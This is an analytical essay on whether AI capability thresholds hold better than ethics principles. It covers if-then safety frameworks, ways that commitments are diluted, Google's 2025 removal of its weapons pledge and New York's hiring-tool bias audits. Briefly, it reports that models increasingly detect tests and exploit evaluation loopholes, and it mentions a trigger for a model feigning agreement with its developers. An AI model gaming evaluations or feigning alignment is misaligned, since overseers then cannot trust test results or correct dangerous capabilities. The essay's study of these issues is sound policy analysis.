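# Do Capability Thresholds Hold Better Than Ethics Principles? How AI Companies' Safety Commitments Weaken

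## What a capability threshold is, and how a commitment is diluted

AI companies have published promises about their own conduct since the late 2010s. The early promises were ethics principles, which are general statements of what a company's AI should be or do, such as "avoid unfair bias", with no stated test or consequence. The first safety framework appeared in September 2023. A safety framework is a company's published policy on severe risks from its most capable models, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. Sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this kind at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluations, counted twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier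 AI Safety Policies* (2025).

Nine of those twelve use capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a specified level of model ability at which the company must apply stronger safeguards, meaning measures against misuse, theft or uncontrolled behaviour of the model. Thresholds are attractive because outsiders could in theory check whether a company kept its commitment, which they can hardly do with an ethics principle. How well they can check in practice depends on who chose the threshold, who measured the model, who interpreted the result, what action followed, and who could rewrite the commitment.

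### A principle beside an if-then commitment

Suppose a critic thinks a company's hiring tool is biased and the company disagrees. Both can cite the principle "avoid unfair bias" in their favour. The principle does not specify how much bias is unfair, how to measure it, or what the company must do if the results are bad, so it is hard to name an event that would break it.

Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, describes the alternative in detail. Under an if-then commitment, if an AI model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the company will delay release or further development if it needs time to put them there. In his worked example, the capability is advising a malicious person, step by step, so well that the person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky describes this person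 as having perhaps a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and suggests that a substantial chance might mean more than 10 percent. If a model can do this, the company may release it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and must store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone with a copy could run) where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A company that cannot manage this should neither release nor store the model.

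The if-then form adds a triggering event and a duty that follows from it. A company breaches the commitment if its model has the capability and the mitigations are not in place, and an outsider with enough access could check both facts. The form also postpones most of the burden, since a company whose models never come near the capability has to do little beyond testing.

### The parts of a commitment

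A company can weaken one part of a promise while leaving the others alone, so it helps to examine each part separately. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) lists risk identification, risk mitigation and risk governance among the usual components of a framework. A finer division into seven parts works better for tracing how a promise weakens.

| Part | "Avoid unfair bias" | Karnofsky's weapons example |
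|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | Bias, undefined | Mass-casualty weapons in the hands of non-experts |
| Trigger | None | The model can stand in for an expert adviser |
| Test | None | Anything from a laboratory trial to written questions |
| Pass mark | None | Left to whoever designs the test |
| Consequence | None | Misuse protection and secure storage, or no release |
| Decision-maker | The company, by default | The company at first, with auditors and regulators later |
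| Amendment rule | None | Unspecified, though an escape clause is possible |

For the weapons example, the ideal test would be an experiment in which ordinary people try to build and release a real weapon, half of them with the model's help and half without. Since nobody can run that experiment, Karnofsky describes a series of substitutes, each cheaper and less like the ideal test than the last. Researchers can have volunteers attempt comparable laboratory work with a harmless organism. They can have a human expert take the model's place and answer volunteers over chat, then turn the transcripts into questions for models. Or they can give the model an exam in biology or chemistry, which was by far the most common method when he wrote.

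A model that fails an easy test of knowledge is unlikely to be able to replace an expert. A high score is much weaker evidence that a model can, because answering questions is easier than guiding a novice through months of practical work. Easy tests are therefore suited to showing, with enough confidence, that a model has not reached a threshold. Once models pass them, a company has to build harder tests or act without knowing whether the models have reached the threshold. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer, so that safeguards are due when tests show that a model is near the threshold, before there is proof that it has reached it.

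All twelve company policies that METR counted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* included provisions for updating the policy. All twelve also included safeguards on release and some form of oversight. Fewer committed to stopping, with nine setting conditions for halting a release and eight setting conditions for halting development.

### Words above, numbers below

Most capability thresholds are written descriptions, though people often call them quantitative. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, set one threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's corresponding threshold is the ability to give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance". Microsoft describes its thresholds as qualitative, arguing that these risks are not yet well understood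 and that qualitative thresholds leave room to adapt. Among the policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, only those of xAI and the coding company Magic relied heavily on numerical benchmarks.

Companies attach numbers to a threshold through pass marks, the scores on particular tests that they take as evidence that a model has, or has not, reached it. Whether "62 percent on this examination" means that a model can "significantly help" is a judgement, and usually the company makes it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from an industry body, leaves open how developers should determine that a model has crossed a threshold. It compares several kinds of threshold. A compute threshold, set by the amount of computation used in training, is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A risk threshold, such as a maximum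 yearly probability of a given number of deaths, is closest to what people care about but very hard to estimate. Capability thresholds are a compromise between the two, and companies use them most.

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, think that the compromise skips a step, which is to set a risk tolerance first. A capability threshold marks what a model can do, while a risk tolerance marks how much expected harm is acceptable. A developer would use the tolerance to derive pairs of measurable limits: if the model reaches a given score on a set of tasks, the safeguards must perform at least to a given level. Any two of the three quantities (tolerance, model score, safeguard performance) determine the third. To connect scores with harm, they propose surveying experts. One could ask, for example, which cybersecurity tasks a model must complete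 before a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large listed company rises by ten percentage points.

Campos and colleagues take civil aviation as their precedent. The US Federal Aviation Administration, rather than manufacturers such as Boeing or Airbus, set the limit on catastrophic failures at fewer than one per billion flight hours. When Campos and colleagues wrote in February 2025, no AI developer had explicitly set a risk tolerance of this kind. Frontier AI has nothing comparable to aviation's decades of accident records, and it is doubtful that expert surveys could supply reliable probabilities for events that have never happened.

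Law has so far done little to close the gap, because developers still write their own thresholds under both California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The bill requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, describe their thresholds in it and comply with what they wrote. The code asks signatories for "measurable" risk tiers.

### Four routes to dilution

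Dilution is a change in a commitment's text, interpretation or application that makes the commitment require less of the company, whether or not the change is justified.

Some loosening is plainly reasonable. If the questions of a biology test leak onto the web, a new model may memorise the answers and score above the pass mark. If the company then replaces the test and the model fails the new one, the commitment requires less of the company than before, but few people would object. Karnofsky expected many early evaluations and mitigations to look ill-conceived within a year or two, and described the whole enterprise as prototyping. A change deserves suspicion when the reason for it has nothing to do with the risk or the test, such as a rival's release date, or when the company already knew its model's score before making the change. Neither proves bad faith, and companies sometimes discover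 that a test was poor because a model scored high on it.

A commitment can lose force by four routes.

A company can dilute a commitment by choosing a lenient threshold, which leaves the broad aim ("prevent catastrophe") unchanged but weakens the specific line meant to serve it. When the threshold is set also matters. *Retroactive if-then commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines triggers that somebody might have written in 2020, including a model that feigns agreement with its developers' aims, and argues that models have since met or nearly met them. Its author chose those triggers already knowing what had happened, so the exercise is open to hindsight. Even so, it identifies a real hazard, which is that people who set a threshold close to what current models can do tend to set it just beyond that.

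A company can reinterpret a threshold without changing its wording. "Significantly" and "meaningfully" don't specify an amount. Someone who took "significantly help a novice" to mean any measurable improvement may, two years later, take it to mean helping the novice all the way through to a working weapon.

A company can dilute a commitment by using the discretion that the text gives its decision-makers to judge whether a model has met the threshold or what response is enough. Google DeepMind's first framework, of May 2024, left wide discretion. As Karnofsky notes, Google defined its capability levels and listed possible mitigations, but did not specify which mitigation went with which level. If a model reached a warning score before the mitigations were ready, Google would pause "or implement additional protocols", and its example was a more precise test.

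A company can also revise the text of its commitment. Google did this in 2025 when it dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, and Anthropic did it in 2026 when it rewrote its commitment to pause.

Some of these routes are easier for outsiders to detect than others. When a company revises its framework, anyone can compare the two public versions. A lenient choice of threshold is also visible, at least to a specialist who can judge whether it is sensible. Reinterpretation and discretion happen inside the company, and outsiders may never learn that a decision was made unless the company publishes its test results and reasoning. A framework with a strict amendment rule but loose wording could therefore look very stable while the company holds itself to less each year.

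A company can also use its discretion to be stricter. It may apply a threshold's safeguards because it cannot rule out that a model has reached the threshold, even if it has not found that the model has done so, which is called precautionary activation. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after testing did not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

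### The case for thresholds

Karnofsky's main argument is that if-then commitments let people act together without first agreeing about the future. Someone who expects dangerous models next year can accept the same commitment as someone who expects them never to arrive, because the second person expects only to pay for some testing, while the first expects the commitment to bind soon. A threshold also gives test designers a definite target and managers a date to work towards. Anthropic reported that its security and misuse teams had to hire much faster to have a chance of being ready in time. Companies can also try out in private what regulators may later require of everyone. Karnofsky helped develop the idea with METR in 2023. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and through her has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The argument does not depend on who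 makes it, but his optimism about how companies would behave should perhaps be given less weight.

He does not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing for large commercial opportunities. He also accepts that companies may include an escape clause, letting them set the commitment aside if a competitor outside the arrangement came close to building more capable models. Such a clause is candid and sensible from a single firm's point of view, but it makes the promise weakest when keeping it would most disadvantage the firm.

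In an older argument from the economics of law, Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when a command gets its content. A rule ("do not exceed 55 miles per hour") has its content before anyone acts, while a standard ("do not drive at an excessive speed") gets much of its content afterwards, when a court decides what counted as excessive. Rules usually take more work to write, but standards usually take more work to interpret, both for people deciding what to do and for whoever judges them later. People are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires of them.

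On Kaplow's account, an ethics principle is a standard and an if-then commitment is an attempt at a rule. The company decides what the commitment requires before it knows which of its products will be affected, and its engineers can then see what they have to build. But the fit is imperfect in two ways. First, a verbal threshold is only partly a rule, because the company decides what words like "significantly" mean only when a particular model arrives. Second, Kaplow assumes an adjudicator who applies the law to past conduct, whereas in a voluntary framework the company writes the command, obeys it and judges its own compliance. When the content is decided therefore matters more than usual, because the company has an interest in the outcome and will fill in whatever the text leaves open.

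Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, apply the same choice to the regulation of frontier AI. They describe a spectrum from principles, such as requiring frontier AI systems to be safe and secure, to rules, such as requiring developers to evaluate models for dangerous capabilities under a specified protocol. Rules give certainty and are easier and less expensive to enforce, but they encourage box-ticking and go out of date, while principles adapt better.

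Although they defend thresholds, Schuett and colleagues advise policymakers to begin mostly with principles and add rules over time. They reason that the risks are poorly understood, that safety practices are immature, and that developers are better placed than regulators to invent new ones. But they say regulators and third parties must watch closely how developers comply, because developers' incentives do not match the public interest. Vagueness is therefore tolerable in the early years only if someone independent supervises developers. Most company frameworks were vague and had little such supervision, so Schuett and colleagues cannot be read as endorsing them as they stood.

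### The case against

The most systematic criticism, Kasirzadeh's *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024), treats a framework as a measuring instrument. Catastrophic risk cannot be observed, so the framework converts what can be, test scores and red-team results (the findings of people who attack a model to expose its weaknesses), into a safety level. As with any instrument, one can then ask whether it measures the right thing and whether different people using it would get the same reading.

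The analysis focuses on version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, and finds six problems. Two are risks that the policy misses: several models that are each below the threshold may together exceed it, and a model may contribute to a disaster without directly causing it. A third is that the highest safety levels had no upper bound and were not yet fully defined, which makes it easy for a company to postpone hard requirements to a level it has yet to describe.

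The remaining three bear more directly on dilution. Anthropic gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe, and Kasirzadeh finds no rigorous justification for those figures. Unexplained figures are easy to change because nobody can show that the new ones are less justified. A developer could argue for a higher number of deaths and so place its system in a lower category. Red-teaming depends on the testers' skill and imagination, and a clean result cannot rule out every possible misuse. Finally, the framework did not hold the developer responsible for false negatives, in which the tests place a dangerous model in too low a class.

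These criticisms apply to one early document, which Anthropic has since rewritten several times. They are also aimed more at bad thresholds than at thresholds in general. Kasirzadeh recommends better-grounded definitions, additional frameworks, binding regulation, and financial penalties tied to the accuracy of a developer's classifications, but does not recommend a return to general principles.

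Better drafting is less able to fix the problem described by Goodhart's law, which is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A school judged on exam results, for example, teaches to the exam to raise its scores. In tests for dangerous capabilities, a company has an incentive to get a low score, because that spares it the cost of safeguards and delay. A model's score depends heavily on how hard the testers try to get good work out of it, through better prompts, extra training or more tools. Without cheating, a team that is short of time before a launch can try less hard. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR counted seven policies out of twelve that addressed this problem.

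Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. This is evidence about models, not about companies gaming their own thresholds, which Goodhart's law would predict but which is much harder to observe. The effect on the pass mark is similar, however, because the same score now supports a weaker conclusion.

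Rules also become outdated, and compute thresholds show this most clearly because they are the most exact. The Frontier Model Forum observes that better algorithms have made it possible to build a risky system with less computation than people had thought necessary. A threshold that once separated dangerous models from harmless ones therefore becomes inaccurate even if nobody changes it. If its author cannot revise it, it will eventually be wrong, but if its author can revise it at will, it offers little protection. I do not think any wording can resolve this dilemma, only shift it to the question of who has the power to revise the threshold.

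### Nine tasks out of twenty

A plain number still leaves much undecided. In an invented example, a company's framework requires stronger safeguards once a model can "significantly assist" a cyberattack. The company measures this with a test of 20 tasks and a pass mark of 50 percent. A new model solves 9 tasks, one short of the pass mark.

Nine out of 20 is 45 percent, so the model is below the pass mark. But the 20 tasks are a sample of all the tasks that the company might have set, and the question is how often the model would succeed across the whole range. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions from small samples, gives the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of tasks and z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, the interval is:

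(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.45 and n = 20, the confidence interval runs from about 26 to 66 percent, and the pass mark is well inside it. The result is compatible with a true success rate of either one third or three fifths.

Whether the company must now add safeguards depends on how the score is compared with the threshold, which the framework may not specify. If only the raw score counts, no safeguards are required, because 9 is below 10. If safeguards are required only when the company has shown that the model is above 50 percent, the lower end of the interval must be above that mark, which takes at least 15 correct tasks. If safeguards are required unless the company can rule out that the model has reached the threshold, the upper end must be below the mark, which means the model can solve at most 5 tasks. Three companies using these different rules could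 truthfully publish the same pass mark, but a score from 6 to 14 would require safeguards under the third rule and not under the second.

Adding tasks narrows the interval slowly. With 200 tasks and the same 45 percent, the interval still reaches 52 percent, and the test would need about 400 tasks to bring the upper end below the mark. Long, realistic tasks are expensive, so a company will not often have 400 of them.

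Smaller choices can also change the result. Changing one disputed grade would raise the model's score to 10, the pass mark. A second attempt at each task, or another week spent improving the prompts, might do the same. Even an exact success rate would not show whether completing half of these tasks amounts to significant assistance with a real attack, which is what the company promised to act on.

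## Google's AI Principles, 2018 to 2025: commitments without measures

Google published its AI Principles on 7 June 2018, during a dispute with its staff over Project Maven, a US military programme for which it had been developing AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work in April, and dozens resigned in May, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018). Days before publishing the principles, Google confirmed that it would not renew the contract, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

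The principles contained no capability thresholds, tests or pass marks. They are still a useful case because they combined general objectives and specific prohibitions in one short document, and Google treated the two differently when it revised the document seven years later.

### Seven objectives and four exclusions

Google set out seven objectives. AI should be socially beneficial, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, be built and tested for safety, be accountable to people, incorporate privacy design principles, uphold high standards of scientific excellence, and be made available for uses consistent with the other six. The company called these "concrete standards" that would govern its research and products.

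The wording under each heading was looser. On social benefit, Google would proceed where it believed that the likely benefits substantially exceeded the foreseeable risks, so the test was the company's own belief. On bias, it acknowledged that telling fair from unfair biases is not always simple and differs across cultures. It would test systems in constrained environments "in appropriate cases". None of the objectives included a figure, a deadline or a named person who could stop a product.

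Below them stood four kinds of application that Google would not design or deploy:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and anything else that has injuring people, or directly helping to injure them, as its "principal purpose or implementation"
- surveillance tools that breach norms accepted between countries
- technologies with a purpose that conflicts with generally recognised principles of human rights and international law

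A breach of the weapons exclusion would have been the easiest to recognize. If a journalist had obtained a contract for Google to write missile guidance software, the breach would have been clear without a metric. The surveillance exclusion was harder to apply, since governments disagree about which norms are internationally accepted. The exclusion on international law relied on a standard set outside the company, so a court or a human rights body might have given an independent opinion. The ban on overall harm barely restricted Google, which could still proceed despite a material risk of harm if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. This is nearly the same test as in the first objective.

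Even the weapons exclusion was open to dispute in some cases. Software that analyses drone footage may help an operator choose a target, but Google could have argued that the software's principal purpose was analysis. The company also said it would keep working with the military in other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue. Still, the exclusion clearly ruled out some projects, whereas few would clearly have failed an objective such as avoiding unfair bias.

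Google set no rule for how it could amend the document and said only that it was willing to adapt its approach. A later official copy, Google's *AI Principles*, adds a sentence after the list of exclusions: "As our experience in this space deepens, this list may evolve."

### Why a review team could not fail a launch

An objective like "avoid unfair bias" is hard for a reviewer to enforce, as a hypothetical case shows. A company has set a launch date for speech-recognition software, and the reviewer finds that it mishears 6 percent of words from one group of speakers and 10 percent from another. When she objects, the product manager replies that the gap was seven percentage points in the previous version and that the second group had worse microphones. Both may be right on the facts. Because the principle sets no acceptable gap, the reviewer can raise a concern but has no way to show that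 the product fails.

If she wins anyway and the company repairs the software, the harm never happens, and she has nothing to count at her annual appraisal. Measuring the gap would help her only if someone had also set a limit on it. New York's bias audits for hiring tools, for example, set no limit.

Studies of practitioners from around 2020 describe both halves of her problem. They don't name the companies, so they are evidence about the industry and cannot show what happened inside Google. For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, first in interviews and then in workshops where participants helped design a fairness checklist. They found that most fairness work depended on individuals who pushed for it. One participant complained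 that "there's no checkpoint where someone's supposed to say something", so the only way to object was to be a nuisance. Another said that fairness work would not change any of the main metrics the company used to judge its teams.

The same participants drew a contrast with accessibility, or whether people with disabilities can use a product. A checklist had made accessibility requirements clear enough that one person could hold up a launch. One participant recalled that teams at first would not block a launch over accessibility problems, but now definitely did. This is one person's account, but it suggests that a technology company will delay a product for a reason other than revenue once it has defined what counts as failing.

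Interviews from late 2019 with 26 people in 19 organisations show the second half of the problem, the missing credit, most clearly. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, found that 11 of the 26 did responsible-AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs. Most named the lack of metrics that captured the effect of their work as one of their biggest difficulties. They had to translate it into clicks, new users or customer departures, and volunteers struggled to fit it into their performance reviews. Some resorted to asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out. Fear of exposure can substitute for a measure, but only for harms that a reporter would notice. The researchers recruited interviewees through their own contacts and through other interviewees, and people who do this work are likely to notice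 what obstructs it, so the proportions may not hold across the industry.

Some of the practitioners whom Rakova and colleagues interviewed thought misleading metrics were a bigger threat than having no metrics. A participant in Madaio and colleagues' checklist study warned that any item asking whether a team had met a given number would be easy to game "without making things more fair". The researchers therefore put no thresholds in their checklist, which asks teams to define their own fairness criteria and scrutinise their plans against them. Microsoft, where most of the researchers worked, published it as the *AI Fairness Checklist*. A team that uses it has to have the discussion that the reviewer wanted, but the team also decides the outcome.

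Conditions have improved since then. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Many participants in the early studies had never tested for fairness, or had done so only after a public incident. From 2023 onwards, researchers more often found dedicated roles and established testing procedures, and managers at some companies had begun judging staff partly on good documentation. So the finding that this work earns no credit no longer holds everywhere. However, interviews were by far the most common method, and only two of the studies ran controlled experiments. The review is therefore much better evidence that companies have built procedures than that the procedures stop bad products.

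Uncertainty about the goal itself has lasted longer. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product roles about their use of generative AI. About 77 percent of those surveyed said it was unclear what "responsibility" looks like, while 46 percent reported a lack of resources and 37 percent a lack of incentives. One interviewee said that promotions depended on shipping products, so somebody who stopped a launch without offering a way forward was in the way.

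### Whether principles can do more

As practitioners ran into these difficulties, *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) offered a general explanation. By then, at least 84 initiatives had published AI principles, which had come to resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argues that the resemblance is misleading because medicine supports its principles with four things that AI development lacks.

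Doctors share the aim of patient health and have a duty to put patients' interests first, whereas a company's employees owe their main duty to its shareholders. Medicine has a long professional history, including scandals that forced doctors to write down specific obligations. It also has established methods for turning principles into daily practice, such as ethics committees that rule on hard cases. A medical board can take away a doctor's licence, but a software engineer expelled from a professional association can keep working.

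The part of the argument most relevant to Google is that "fairness" and "dignity" are what philosophers call essentially contested concepts, which reasonable people interpret in conflicting ways because their political and moral beliefs differ. Two companies can endorse fairness and not discover that they disagree about what it means until each has to build something. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found this pattern in the guidelines that existed at the time. The guidelines converged on transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy, but differed substantially on how to interpret these principles and put them into practice. Mittelstadt adds that a developer gives up nothing by signing such a code, immediately improves its reputation, and gives policymakers a reason not to regulate.

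A company could agree that principles alone guarantee nothing and still argue that they help. *From What to How* (2019), a review of tools for putting AI ethics into practice, concedes that the gap between principles and practice is large, but argues that designing AI jointly would be harder without a common framework. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) goes further and proposes that a company's auditors use its declared principles as a "North Star", checking each model against them before deployment. Rakova and colleagues describe this auditing framework as the work of a small team at Google, so people inside the company tried to turn general principles into a working procedure.

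Vagueness may have benefits. Rakova and colleagues describe earlier research on corporate privacy, which found that broad, ambiguous legal requirements gave in-house privacy officers power because firms had to rely on their judgement about what the law required. Mittelstadt similarly grants that ambiguity can, at best, let people make an ethical requirement specific to its context.

The survey by Smith and colleagues, who include Mittelstadt, gives the reply some support. People whose organisations had responsible-AI principles were more likely to report each of the survey's eight practices, which ranged from protecting private data to auditing AI tools. A written policy on generative AI, which is more specific than a set of principles, was most strongly associated with adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), with an odds ratio of about 14. The difference in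 probability is smaller than that figure suggests. If 5 percent of people without a policy did such testing, an odds ratio of 14 would imply that a little over 40 percent of people with one did, which is about eight times the share. The survey also cannot show whether principles lead to these practices or whether companies that take the subject seriously adopt both.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Principles can guide judgement when someone has the authority to turn them into requirements and a reason to do so. The privacy officers were backed by a law, and doctors are overseen by licensing boards. Google's reviewers had whatever authority Google chose to give them, and outsiders could not tell from the principles how much that was.

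### The revision of February 2025

Google revised the principles in early February 2025 through a blog post, *Responsible AI*, by James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The post replaced the earlier structure with three "core tenets": bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Google also removed the list of applications it would not pursue.

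| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits and risks | Proceed where likely benefits "substantially exceed" foreseeable risks | Assess whether benefits "substantially outweigh" potential risks |
| Google's role | Consider whether the technology is a general-purpose tool or a custom product | Consider whether the work is bespoke or uses widely available technology |
| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles | Stay consistent with widely accepted principles |
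| Weapons | No technology whose principal purpose is to injure people | No exclusion |
| Surveillance | None that violates internationally accepted norms | No separate exclusion |

Manyika and Hassabis gave several reasons. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use. Bodies such as the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization had published common frameworks since 2018. They also cited a global competition for AI leadership. They believed that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

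The first reason has some force, because a company that sells general tools to millions of customers cannot foresee every use, and a prohibition written for a narrower technology may fit badly. But the 2018 exclusion covered only technologies that Google itself would design or deploy and whose principal purpose or implementation was to cause injury, so it already did not restrict most general-purpose tools. The common frameworks would be a good reason if they contained an equivalent limit, but the post does not identify one. Competition may justify a democracy in wanting AI weapons, and many people find that argument persuasive, but it has no bearing on whether such weapons have become less dangerous or the old wording harder to apply.

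The post mentions neither weapons nor surveillance and does not disclose that Google had removed anything from the 2018 text. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on 4 February that the section was gone. The next day, Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025) compared the old wording with the new, which promises "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence. Bicheno (2025), in *If you don’t like Google’s AI principles… well, it has others*, remarked that plenty of media had spotted the change even though Google had not highlighted it.

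### Did the exclusions have to be deleted?

One reading is that Google could weaken its general objectives through interpretation, so it didn't need to delete them, but could escape the specific exclusions only by deleting them in public. A comparison of the two texts largely supports this. The revision kept, almost word for word, the weighing of benefits against risks and the question about Google's own role, both of which had always been left to Google's judgment. It removed the two exclusions that named a particular kind of product.

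This reading needs some correction, however, because Google also rewrote the objectives, folding seven into three tenets, although the press coverage was about weapons and surveillance. Outsiders also cannot confirm that Google ever weakened an objective by interpretation. The company may have held its products to a stricter or laxer idea of "unfair bias" in 2024 than in 2018, but outsiders cannot tell which, because the text did not specify how much bias was acceptable in either year. The practitioner studies make quiet weakening plausible across the industry, but they do not establish that it happened at Google.

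Google may not have needed to remove the exclusions. It could have kept the sentence about weapons and read "principal purpose" narrowly in each contract. It may have wanted to be free to take on work that no honest reading would have allowed, or to avoid arguing with its employees over every borderline case, as it had over Project Maven. The published reasons fit either explanation.

Whether a part of the principles survived depended more on how far an outsider could check it than on whether Google had called it an objective or an exclusion. The ban on technologies that cause overall harm came first on the list of exclusions, but its balancing test made it as flexible as any objective, and that test is still there. In February 2026, *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026) said that Google was applying "our AI Principles" to its products. Google used the same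 name in 2018, so only someone who compares the texts will know that the commitment has changed.

Precise wording therefore made it easy to see that Google had weakened its commitments, and when, but did little to prevent it. The principles did not require Google to give notice of changes, explain them or get consent from anyone outside the company. The weapons exclusion was also easier to apply than a capability threshold, because a company knows when it has agreed to build a weapon but has to test a model to find out what the model can do.

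## New York's bias audits for hiring tools: a measure without a limit

Responsible-AI reviewers struggled to stop products partly because nobody had given them a way to measure unfairness. New York City has since required such a measure for some hiring software. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), employers that use certain automated tools to help choose whom to hire must commission a bias audit every year and publish a summary of the results. The law came into force in July 2023, and *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first anywhere to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law sets no limit on the bias an audit may find, so its record gives some idea of how much a measure achieves without one.

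### How the audit works

An employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must have no job with, or significant financial interest in, the employer or the vendor. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool, at least ten business days before doing so. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

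The auditor calculates a selection rate for each group, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. The groups are the sexes, racial and ethnic categories, and combinations of the two, such as Asian women. The auditor then works out an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 30 of the men and 20 of the women. The selection rates are 30 and 20 percent, so the women's impact ratio is 20/30, or 0.67. The men have a ratio of 1 because they are the most selected group.

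When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the city requires the auditor to compare only the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. That median may be far from the score an employer requires. In a hypothetical case, 52 percent of men and 48 percent of women score above the median, a ratio of 0.92. But the employer interviews only the top tenth, which includes 13 percent of the men and 7 percent of the women, so the ratio of interview rates is 0.54.

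### No pass mark

People usually compare impact ratios with 0.8, a figure from federal guidelines of 1978. Under this "four-fifths rule", agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Adverse impact means that a practice disproportionately excludes a group, whether or not anyone intended it. The women's ratio of 0.67 would be a warning sign under the rule.

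New York City adopted the formula without the threshold. In one worked example in the city's final rule, Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33 on a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", and the rule attaches no consequence to that. The city's published guidance confirms that employers need not act on an audit's outcome, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. An employer can therefore comply with this law by publishing a ratio of 0.33, but would break it by failing to publish, even if its tool treated every group identically.

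An employer with a low ratio can still face claims under other laws. In December 2025 New York State amended its human rights law to expressly recognise claims based on a practice's discriminatory effect, so a rejected applicant might cite a published ratio of 0.67 in court.

Federal policy is moving the other way. On 16 October 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on workplace discrimination, sent a rule for review that would withdraw the interpretive parts of its 1978 guidelines. These probably include the guidance on identifying adverse impact, according to *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (National Law Review, 2026). The commission had planned final action for November. It has also proposed ending the yearly workforce reports whose race and sex categories the city's law uses (*Another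 Rescission Mission*, National Law Review, 2026). Employers in the city would still have to calculate the ratio, but the 0.8 benchmark for interpreting it would lose much of its official standing. A federal agency can withdraw this benchmark, which employers cannot change themselves, for reasons unrelated to hiring software.

### The ratio outside its legal context

Well before the city's audits began, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, objected that computer scientists had taken the ratio out of its original legal setting. A claimant in a discrimination case must choose a suitable comparison population, use a statistical test to show that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and link it to a particular practice. The employer can reply that the practice serves a business need, and the case may then depend on whether a less discriminatory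 alternative was available. Regulators with few resources use the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb outside court, but judges give more weight to significance tests.

These invented figures show how the ratio and a significance test can lead to different conclusions. The last column gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the tool treated both groups alike.

| Applicants in each group | Selected | Impact ratio | Probability by chance |
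|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 and 20 | 0.67 | About 10 percent |
| 1,000 | 300 and 200 | 0.67 | Under 0.01 percent |
| 10,000 | 3,000 and 2,700 | 0.90 | Under 0.01 percent |

With 100 applicants in each group, a tool can fall below four-fifths even though chance might explain the gap, while with 10,000 in each group, a tool can pass even though chance almost certainly doesn't explain it. The ratio also changes if one compares rejections instead of selections. If a tool selects 30 percent of men and 20 percent of women, the ratio of selection rates is 20/30, or 0.67, but the ratio of rejection rates is 70/80, or 0.88.

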